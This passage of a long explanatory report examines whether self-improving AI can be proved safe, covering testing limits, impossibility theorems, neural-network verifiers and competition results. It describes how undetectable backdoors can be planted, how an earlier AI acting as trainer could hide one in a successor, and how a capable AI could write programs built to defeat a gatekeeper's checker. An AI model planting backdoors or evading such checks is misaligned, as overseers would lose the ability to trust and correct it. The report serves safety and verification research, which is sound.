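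Adding layers also helps less than it seems. If two layers each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100 million cases, but cases that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testers can't easily confirm independence either, because a shared failure might be too rare to appear in a century of testing but still too common to meet the target. AI monitors that watch other AI models seem likely to have this problem, since developers train both on much the same text.

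### The older case for transparent methods

In 2013, when neural networks were one method among many, it still seemed possible to avoid the problem by choosing a different kind of AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, set out the reasoning in its *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. He argued that testing a black box gives some confidence, but a system that people can inspect also allows other checks, including proof. In a logic-based program, for instance, each piece of knowledge is a statement with an exact meaning, and an engineer can look for contradictions among these statements. But the most useful methods were mostly the least transparent, so Muehlhauser saw an opportunity to invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones easier to understand.

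Muehlhauser described this as a common view but doubted parts of it. A logic-based system with 200 rules may be easy to follow, but one with 100,000 rules may not be. Some of the apparent transparency might also come from a good user interface rather than the method. Proof had limits even for conventional software. People often cited one project as a major success for formal methods, though only about a tenth of the system had gone through them.

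The diagnosis has held up better than the remedy. The more capable methods did turn out to be less transparent, and developers chose capability. No logic-based system is nearly as capable as the language models that now write most of Anthropic's code, so a developer who insisted on a transparent design for the whole system would give up nearly everything that makes modern AI useful. The other half of the proposal, making opaque methods easier to understand, has become a research field. Transparent methods are also still useful in the small guards that Bloomfield and Rushby want around a learned system, where the guard's job is narrow enough for people to write down.

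### Trust earned by experience

People rely on many things they can't explain, so a supporter of the bottom-up view can fairly ask why AI should be different. Doctors prescribed some drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked. In his own essay, Muehlhauser calls the human brain mostly a black box, yet taxi passengers rely on human drivers.

Drug regulators use the same arithmetic as aircraft engineers but accept a weaker result. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, explains that they apply the rule of three to side effects that no one in a trial experienced. After a trial with 3,000 patients, such an effect could still occur in one of every 1,000 people who take the drug. Monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale because some side effects are discovered only then. But a drug stays the same from year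 to year, and it can't behave better because it is being tested.

People are a harder case for the top-down side, because they change and most of them drive more carefully during a driving test, yet society manages. It does so partly because people resemble one another, so experience with other drivers is some guide to a new one, and because one bad driver can do only so much damage before somebody intervenes. A new AI model, however, may not resemble the last one in the ways that matter, and thousands of copies with the same weights share the same faults, so a single fault can do more damage before anyone intervenes.

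Driverless cars are closer to self-improving learned systems, since they depend on trained networks that their makers keep updating. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. Injury crashes are common enough that this comparison is good evidence, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the networks.

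Deaths are much rarer, so comparing death rates takes far more driving. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that the United States has a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. By the rule of three, a company would need nearly 300 million miles without a death just to show that its cars are no worse than human drivers. The public may expect machines to be much safer than that. If the target were a hundred times better than people, which Bloomfield and Rushby find plausible, the company would need about 30 billion miles without a death. Those miles would come from many different versions of the software.

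An average can also hide a situation that the cars handle badly. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones, and that one had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. The company says there were no injuries or collisions, so these incidents would not affect its injury statistics. Because freeway work zones make up a tiny share of all miles driven, cars could handle them badly for a long time before the average changed noticeably.

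The ban is evidence for learning from experience as well as a warning about it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking breaches of lesser safety rules, such as keeping a metre away from pedestrians, because these often come before serious accidents. California acted on such warnings before anyone died, and the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. This worked because people could see the mistakes, the mistakes did little harm, and the cars could not overrule the regulator.

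Bloomfield and Rushby accept some learning by doing for new technology, but not where a failure would be irreversible, because nobody could then apply the lesson. Some failures of self-improving AI would be irreversible. If a coding agent breaks a program, its users notice and restore the old version, but a fault that makes a model train its successors badly could spread through several generations before anyone saw its effects. By then, the older versions might be checking the newer ones.

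## What the impossibility theorems rule out

If testing cannot establish a very low failure rate, the alternative is to examine the system itself and prove that it is safe. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that such a proof is mathematically impossible. Most rely on theorems that logicians proved between the 1930s and the 1970s. These theorems are correct, but they rule out less than some of the papers conclude.

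### Rice's theorem

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm, D, existed, a programmer could use it to write a program G that takes the text of any program and runs D to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. G would then loop forever if D's output was "stops", and stop if it was "never stops". When run on its own text, G would do the opposite of whatever D predicted, so D would be wrong about G and therefore cannot exist.

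The same difficulty applies to judging safety. For any program M and any input, we can write a new program that runs M on that input in a sealed simulation and, if the simulation stops, opens a vault that should stay shut. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops on that input. An algorithm that could correctly judge the safety of every program would therefore also solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

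Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which are easy to check.

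The theorem is about a checker that must give a verdict on every program. A checker that may answer "don't know" can correctly approve millions of programs, including one that prints zero and stops, which obviously never opens the safe. For some short programs, nobody can yet tell whether they are safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote the paper.

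Anyone can read that program and see how it works, so the difficulty doesn't come from opacity. Engineers verify some ordinary software even though Rice's theorem applies to it as much as to trained networks, so the theorem can't explain why trained systems are harder to verify.

It also assumes unlimited time and memory. A single pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so it always finishes. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can compute anything a program can. But according to the survey of earlier work in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), this result concerns transformers that write out intermediate steps as a chain of thought. The proof also needs an idealised model that handles texts of any length. The theorem applies more directly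 to AI agents that write and run code, because that code could be any program.

### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle studies a case in which an AI assistant submits programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code which ones may run. The gatekeeper has a rulebook of permitted programs and another of forbidden ones, and each entry needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

For the rule "never open the safe", the forbidden list can be complete. If a program opens the safe after 5,000 steps, the number 5,000 is evidence that the gatekeeper can check by running the program for that many steps. The permitted list cannot also be complete, because the gatekeeper could then search for both kinds of evidence at once and always find one, which would solve the halting problem.

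Other rules are worse because no list of the programs that obey them, or of the programs that break them, can be complete. One example is the rule that a program must eventually answer every request. A program that has answered a million requests may still fail on the next, and one that hasn't answered yet may only be slow. Another example is a confidentiality rule that requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. Two reports that match so far may differ later, and a report that seems too short may be unfinished.

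For any rulebook that never permits an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle can also construct a safe program that the rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook permits it, and opens the safe if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the rulebook would be permitting an unsafe program, so none exists. The search therefore never ends and the safe stays shut, which makes the program safe but uncertified. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the evidence.

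A time limit makes these questions decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program for the whole period. But no checker can always be right and always be much faster than that full run. A program can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any prediction that arrives before the time is up is wrong.

Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the ingredients are classical and credits the safe-opening construction to earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues. His paper's new contributions are to treat compliance and violation separately and to identify exactly which rules about visible behaviour can be confirmed from finite evidence. The paper does not claim that real agents fail. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases came from programs built to defeat the checker and rarely arose by chance.

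A capable AI could write such programs on purpose, but a gatekeeper who refuses every program that lacks evidence of safety would keep them out. The gatekeeper would also turn away some safe and useful programs. Pérez-Acle shows that this can be acceptable. The gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, and either decision is acceptable for the rest.

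### A theorem about self-modification

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends Rice's theorem to systems that change themselves. Its part on fixed systems mostly restates older results, including Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list exactly the logical statements that hold in every finite structure of every size. Gumbau Mezquita takes this to mean that undecidability applies even to finite hardware, but accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether a statement holds in any single finite structure. Developers need to certify only the machines they will use, not machines of every possible size.

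The part on self-modification treats it as a fixed update rule that turns each program into its next version. The update preserves a program's status if a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe. Under certain assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status. This follows from Rice's theorem, because whether the update preserves a program's status is itself a non-trivial behavioural property.

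The proof assumes that a program which never produces any output counts as unsafe, both before and after the update, and that the update makes at least one safe program unsafe. It also assumes that the effect of an update depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written. This last assumption fits neural networks poorly, because two networks with different weights can behave identically, and the same training step may then change their behaviour in different ways.

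Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when people know the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. The paper's own example shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the update produces a program that can only answer the input 0. No updated program is ever safe, so a one-line algorithm that always predicts "no" is always right. No algorithm can decide whether the current version is safe, but the conclusion is about cases where people already know that it is.

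Some update rules are impossible to certify in general, even when every current version is safe. Suppose the current version prints a number *c* and stops, and the update replaces it with a program that simulates program number *c* and does something unsafe if the simulation stops. A method that could tell, for every *c*, whether the next version is safe would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

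Other self-modifying systems are easy to prove safe. If version *k* prints the number *k* and stops, and each update raises *k* by one, then the system changes forever and never opens the safe. This contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's broader conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. Whether a system can have one depends on which changes it can make. It could, for example, reject every change that it cannot prove safe, although this is harder than it sounds because Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

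### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list itself can print them.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) encodes an AI's input, its output and a safety policy as a single string *x*. It shows that for any formal system that proves only true statements, there is a threshold for *n* above which the system cannot prove, for any *x*, that "*x* complies with the policy and has complexity greater than *n*".

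Suppose the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large *n*. A program could then search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that proves such a statement for a chosen *n*, and print the *x* in that statement. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the digits of *n*, so for large *n* it is far shorter than *n* bits. But it prints *x*, so the complexity of *x* is less than *n*, and the system has proved something false.

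Gregory Chaitin published essentially this theorem in 1974. Hasan adds the clause about the policy, but the proof never uses it. Only the claim about complexity can't be proved, so the theorem doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. For example, if the policy is that the last bit of *x* must be 0, half of all strings comply, including extremely complex ones. A verifier can certify any of them by reading the last bit, without proving how complex the string is.

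### When the system is finite

A network whose inputs have a fixed size has only finitely many possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all. The obstacle is then the amount of computation that checking requires, which researchers have studied for networks built from *ReLUs*, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into 0.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that a simple kind of question about neural networks is NP-complete. Given limits on a network's inputs and outputs, the question is whether any input within the input limits produces an output within the output limits. If the output limits describe something dangerous, "no" means that the network is safe in this respect. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method finds such an input quickly in every case.

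The proof turns a well-known type of puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has a set of switches, each with the value 0 or 1, and a list of conditions such as "*a* is on, or *b* is on, or *c* is off". For this condition the network computes

*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*a* + *b* + (1 − *c*))).

If at least one part of the condition is true, the inner sum is at least 1, the maximum is 0, and *y* is 1. If no part is true, *y* is 0. The network computes one such *y* for each condition and adds them up. With 50 conditions, the output can reach 50 only if some setting of the switches meets every condition. A fast method for checking networks would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly, and through them a great many other problems.

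The original argument did not bound the size of the numbers in a proposed input. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies that bound. The problem stays hard even for networks with a single layer, according to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with 300 of them could require a checker to consider 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Yet Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size, partly because many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter. This counts against *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), which uses a similar hardness result and four other arguments to conclude that no system can be both AI and safety-critical in the usual engineering sense. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann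 (2026) also doubts that general guarantees are possible, but notes that worst-case hardness doesn't make every restricted system hard to verify.

Language models take texts of varying length, which can make checking them require far more computation still. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that reads a text and either accepts or rejects it. Each position in the text copies information from exactly one other position, whereas in an ordinary transformer it gathers a weighted average from other positions. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is *EXPSPACE-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory exponential in the size of the problem. Under standard assumptions, the time needed in the worst case is doubly exponential. If "accept" stands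 for a forbidden action, solving this problem means determining whether any text could trigger that action.

The proof relies on the fact that small transformers can check very long lists. To check that a text lists 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, a transformer only has to compare each number with the one before it. With *n* bits instead of four, the list has 2ⁿ entries. Bergsträßer and colleagues put many such lists below one another and also compare each entry with the one above it. They thereby construct transformers of modest size whose shortest accepted text has a length of at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which for *n* = 10 is a number with 309 digits.

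Nobody could enter a text that long, and a model with a limit on input length could never receive it. The extra difficulty arises only when the shortest dangerous text is this long, so the result is less alarming than it looks. If that text is short enough to enter, a checker can confirm the danger by running the model on it, and the problem is again like the one for ReLU networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues also leave open how compactly ordinary transformers can represent such lists, and they describe the evidence on whether training finds compact solutions as mixed.

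### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The hardness results so far concern a checker that must handle every network. In cryptography, an attacker can choose a hard case. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger known to whoever planted it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about backdoors, both under standard cryptographic assumptions.

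According to the first theorem, a malicious trainer can give any model a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by running the model on inputs. The second theorem applies to certain training methods. With these, even an inspector who also has the model's architecture, weights and training data cannot efficiently tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

The second theorem applies to methods that train on top of randomly chosen features, which is not how developers make language models. Both theorems assume that somebody plants the backdoor on purpose, so they don't show that ordinary training produces one by accident. In self-improvement, however, the trainer may be an earlier AI. If people have reason to distrust that AI, inspecting its successor and finding no backdoor may not be enough to reassure them, and they would need some control over the training.

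Ordinary training probably can't create the strongest kind of backdoor from labelled examples alone. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels in its training data. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker had can run the same training procedure and recover the secret rule that defines the trigger. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

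This helps only a defender who already has examples of the trigger. Someone who doesn't know that a backdoor exists usually has no such examples, and Kaneko's theorem does not cover detection.

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for tasks whose correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is always the same multiple of the input, and a user wants the answer for 7. The user picks a large random number *r*, runs the model on *r* and on *r* + 7, and subtracts the first answer from the second. The difference is the answer for 7, and neither random-looking input is likely to be the trigger. The defence works without access to the weights, but it requires a known relation between the correct answers to different questions, and no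 one has such a relation for good medical advice or safe code.

### Designing systems to be verifiable

When people cite the halting problem, Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who argues for provably safe systems, replies that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design their systems to be verifiable. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) develops the same reply in more detail. It proposes starting with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

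This is a correct answer to Rice's theorem, and the lift circuit, with its four cases, is a small example. The reply is less convincing when Melo and colleagues apply it to AI. They want every system to halt after a limited number of steps because, they argue, its other properties then become decidable. That is true only if the number of possible inputs is also limited. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, simulates program M for *n* steps, and opens the safe if M has halted by then. This program always halts, but deciding whether any *n* makes it open the safe requires deciding whether M ever halts, which no algorithm can do for every M.

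When the inputs have a fixed length of *L* bits, a checker can try all 2ᴸ of them, though Melo and colleagues concede that this is usually impractical. They suggest instead running a "judge" program on each output and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless one. The system is then exactly as safe as the judge's definition of safety, and they admit that writing this definition is the main difficulty. They also point out that an agent can undo the guarantee by running a model in a loop, because the judge may approve each output separately without checking what the whole sequence does. Their remedy is a counter that forces the loop to end.

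Whether training produces systems that are verifiable by design depends on what "verifiable by design" means. Verification is decidable for any network with fixed-size inputs and a limit on its steps, whatever its weights. That includes the hard-to-verify networks of Katz and colleagues, so decidability doesn't make a proof practical to find. Omohundro's reply needs systems for which somebody can actually find a proof, and gradient descent doesn't select for them. If two networks have the same loss, nothing in the training objective favors the one that is easier to verify.

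The hardness theorems don't show that trained networks are hard to verify either. Katz and colleagues built their hard networks by hand to represent puzzles, and the trained networks they examined were much easier to verify than the worst case. Experiments are needed to find out how hard a particular trained network is to verify.

Developers can also build some properties into the structure around the weights. Melo and colleagues give the example of a model that scores how likely a picture is to show a cat. The score should lie between 0 and 1, and a final step that cuts off anything outside this range guarantees that it does, whatever the weights are. As with the software that keeps a drone inside its airspace, this guarantee still holds after retraining unless the AI can remove the step. The score can still be wrong, though. A model that gives every dog a score of 0.99 meets the requirement,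 and ruling that out would take a proof about the weights themselves.

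## Proving properties of a trained network

People can prove things about a network that nobody understands, because a network is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple functions such as the ReLU. The proof has to show that every input in a set *X* gives an output in a set *Y*. For the camera above the lift doors, *X* might contain every picture that differs from a certain photograph by at most one shade in each pixel, and *Y* every score that counts as "person". A *verifier* is a program that searches for such a proof, or for a *counterexample*, an input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*. *X* is usually far too large to check one input at a time, so the verifier analyses many inputs at once.

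### A proof by hand

Suppose a small network sets the pressure of a lift's brake. It has two inputs, the sensor readings *x*₁ and *x*₂, which each lie between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

*a* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*b* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

The output is *y* = *b* − *a*, and the requirement is that *y* must never be negative.

*Interval propagation* tracks the range of each number through the network. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, *a* lies between 0 and 1, and *b* lies between 0 and 2. The lowest *y* these ranges allow is the smallest *b* minus the largest *a*, which is −1, so the requirement remains unproved. The bound is correct but too loose. *b* is 0 only if both readings are 0, and *a* is 1 only if *x*₁ is 1, so no input produces both values. Interval propagation can't rule out this combination because it doesn't track how *a* and *b* depend on the same readings.

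The remedy is to look at the units case by case. Unit *b* has only one case, because *x*₁ + *x*₂ is never negative and the ReLU leaves it alone. Unit *a* has two:

- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *a* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, so *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.
- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, then *a* = 0, so *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is also at least 0.

These cases cover every input, so the pressure is never negative. The proof doesn't require knowing what *a* and *b* are for, or why training produced these weights.

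### Scaling the procedure up

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so a verifier can't split them all in a large network. Better bounds make many of the splits unnecessary. *Linear relaxation* encloses each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. For a unit whose incoming value *z* lies between −1 and 1, the ReLU never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. In the brake network, *a* is therefore at most (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2, and

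*y* ≥ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5*x*₁ + 1.5*x*₂ − 0.5.

The right-hand side is never below −0.5. This bound is tighter than −1 because the lines are still written in terms of the readings. It would prove without splitting that *y* never falls below −0.6, but it is too weak to prove the actual requirement.

*Branch-and-bound* combines the two ideas. The verifier computes a linear bound for all of *X* and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it picks an undecided unit, splits it into its two cases, and computes a new bound for each. It drops any case it has proved and splits the rest again. It stops when no cases remain, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

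α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026, works this way. CROWN is a method for computing linear bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the α part tunes the bounds by gradient steps, much as training tunes weights. This is possible because several lines fit underneath a ReLU, and some give tighter results than others. The β part uses what each split has established, such as *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, when computing the bounds. Graphics processors carry out this arithmetic for many cases at once.

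### The aircraft networks

In 2017, Katz and colleagues examined networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Forty-five networks with 300 ReLUs each could replace the table and take up less than three megabytes. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests couldn't rule out bad advice between the tested points.

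Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with their verifier, Reluplex. In one set of situations with another aircraft directly ahead, they proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict", which took just under eight hours in total. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took about four and a half days and 1.5 million splits for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four.

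Reluplex also found an input for which one network's advice disagreed with the original table, a fault that the researchers planned to fix by retraining. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the mistake was in the specification.

### What verifiers can do now

At VNN-COMP 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks of ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. Some of the speed comes from better hardware. One of the three, Vibecheck, finished second overall. Its developers made it in two months by having Claude write the code.

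The main part of the competition had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems concern tiny text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the rest. The competing teams vote on which sets of problems to include, so these figures don't predict how often a verifier would succeed on a network from industry. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 24 sets.

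| Networks | Weights | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

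The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, and the image generators, some of which are transformers, have only five inputs. The small vision transformers were much harder for their size. A transformer multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and straight lines enclose a product less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. The people who set these problems had already simplified the vision transformers to two or three layers.

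Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems. That may not mean much, because the problem-setters had removed the pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so a wrongly reported proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

Verifiers have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, in a set of problems designed to expose unsound verifiers. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a certificate that a separate program can check. This would be especially valuable when an AI has written the verifier, as with Vibecheck, because people would then need to trust only the checking program.

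### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can change the training objective so that it favours networks that are easier to verify. In one common form of *certified training*, the training procedure uses interval propagation to bound the network's scores over a range of slightly altered pictures, then computes the loss from the worst scores those bounds allow. Lowering this loss favours weights for which even this crude method gives tight bounds.

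Training networks in this way makes them less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly classify more than 95% of the unaltered pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained in this way on the same collection. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 shades out of 255 in every colour value, classified 83.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of pictures that the answer stayed correct under every allowed change. For changes of up to 8 shades, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even after this training, 5% of the checks across six such networks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

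The loss of accuracy may not be inevitable. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes results that extend the universal approximation property of networks to verification, showing roughly that a network can closely approximate a desired function and also have tight interval bounds. But the known construction probably requires a network of exponential size, which would make it impractical.

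### The gap in size

Large open-weight language models have hundreds of billions of weights, over a million times as many as the small vision transformers. Some methods can compute bounds for fairly large networks, and *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) evaluates several of them on networks as large as a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million units. But bounds tend to loosen from layer to layer, and a loose bound may be no more useful than the −1 for the brake.

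Verifiers for language models "do not scale yet to the full model", according to Ladner and Althoff in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues made what may be the most ambitious attempt so far. They checked whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, still predicts the same next word when its input changes slightly. They believe nobody had previously reported such a check of a whole model this large.

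The changes were very small, though. Zhang and colleagues altered the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, typically by 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so *X* contained no real text except the original. Part of the calculation also relied on an estimate from samples. They doubled this estimate for safety, but the result is still weaker than a full proof.

A larger *X* would often make the property false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, GPT-2's predicted next word changed 21% of the time, so no verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same in those cases.

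Understanding part of a network can shorten a proof, but the results so far are limited. The only behaviour that *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies at GPT-2's scale is closing quotation marks, and the proof applies to a specially constructed version rather than the model's original mechanism.

### The gap in meaning

Faster verifiers would not help with the other gap, between the properties people can write down and the ones they care about. In many of the competition's problems, a verifier has to determine whether a network gives a picture the same label when its pixels change slightly. The answer is useful, but it applies only to that picture and slight variations of it. To conclude anything about unchecked pictures, developers have to treat the checked ones as a sample, with the same limits as any other test.

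The text classifiers show that a formal property can leave out much of the requirement behind it. One of them was motivated by a legal duty for chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when someone asks. To state this in a form a verifier could check, researchers took a question such as "Are you a robot?", generated paraphrases, and used a language model to convert each one into 30 numbers, the coordinates of a point. *X* is the smallest box that contains all these points, and the property is that a small network classifies every point in the box as a question of this kind.

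Even with a proof, a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the language model that produces the numbers is unverified. The proof also would not establish that the chatbot answers honestly once the classifier has recognised the question. A counterexample is hard to interpret too, because a point in the box might not correspond to any sentence.

Finding sets *X* and *Y* for "does not deceive" is much harder. Whether a sentence deceives someone depends on what is true, what the listener already believes and what the speaker is trying to achieve. The same words can be honest in one conversation and misleading in another, so no fixed set of acceptable outputs would work. A specification could include the circumstances as part of the input, but someone would then have to describe all of them mathematically.

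The standard for acceptable behavior can also change while the network stays the same. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The advice is harmless at first, but it could become dangerous if a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar bond.

Machines with simple physical goals are in a better position, but even there the ACAS Xu proofs cover only the advice the network gives. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that an aircraft following this advice avoids a collision. Such a proof also requires a description of how aircraft move, and researchers have developed certificates for learned controllers that include this kind of description.

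### When the weights change

A proof applies to particular weights. Suppose that further training changes the formula for the brake from *y* = *b* − *a* to *y* = *b* − 1.1*a*. With readings of 1 and 0, both units equal 1, so the output is now −0.1 and the network breaks its requirement. The old proof is still correct, but it concerns a network that is no longer in use.

Some proofs show that a network meets its requirement with a margin. If the requirement had been that *y* never falls below −0.5, the original network would have met it with a margin of 0.5. Since *a* is never more than 1, the update can lower *y* by at most 0.1, so the requirement would still hold without a new search. This works less well in a deep network, where a change to an early layer passes through all the later ones. The estimate of its possible effect grows through those layers and can soon exceed the margin.

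A verifier can also account for future updates by letting the weights vary within a range. For *y* = *b* − *wa*, with *w* anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, the output never falls below −0.2. A single proof covers every update that keeps *w* in that range. NNV, one of the tools in the competition, can analyse such changes to weights. But a wider range gives looser bounds, and if a system keeps learning, its weights may move outside any range narrow enough to give useful bounds.

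If neither method is enough, the verifier can reuse the list of cases from the old proof. Every ReLU is either active or inactive whatever the weights are, so the old cases still cover every input. The verifier only has to compute a new bound for each case and split the cases whose bounds are no longer good enough. A search with *n* splits computes about 2*n* bounds and ends with *n* + 1 cases, so starting from those cases saves roughly half the bounds and the work of choosing the splits. This helps, but a network that was far too large to verify before would still be too large.

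Ladner and Althoff propose dividing a language model into its successive blocks and proving, for each block, that any input inside its box gives an output inside the next block's box. Developers could then retrain one block and keep the proofs for the others, as long as the retrained block's outputs still fit in the next block's box. But ordinary training changes all the blocks at once, and the method doesn't yet work for a whole model. In one layer of GPT-2, the set they used was about five times too small.

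A successor from a fresh training run is harder still to verify, because its units don't correspond to those of the old network. The specification may carry over if the inputs and outputs mean the same thing, but the verifier has to start the proof again. This is practical for networks like those of ACAS Xu. All 186 checks would take less than six hours even if each used its full time limit, so developers could repeat them after every update. No such proof exists for the language models that now help to build their successors.

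## Recovering a readable design from a trained network

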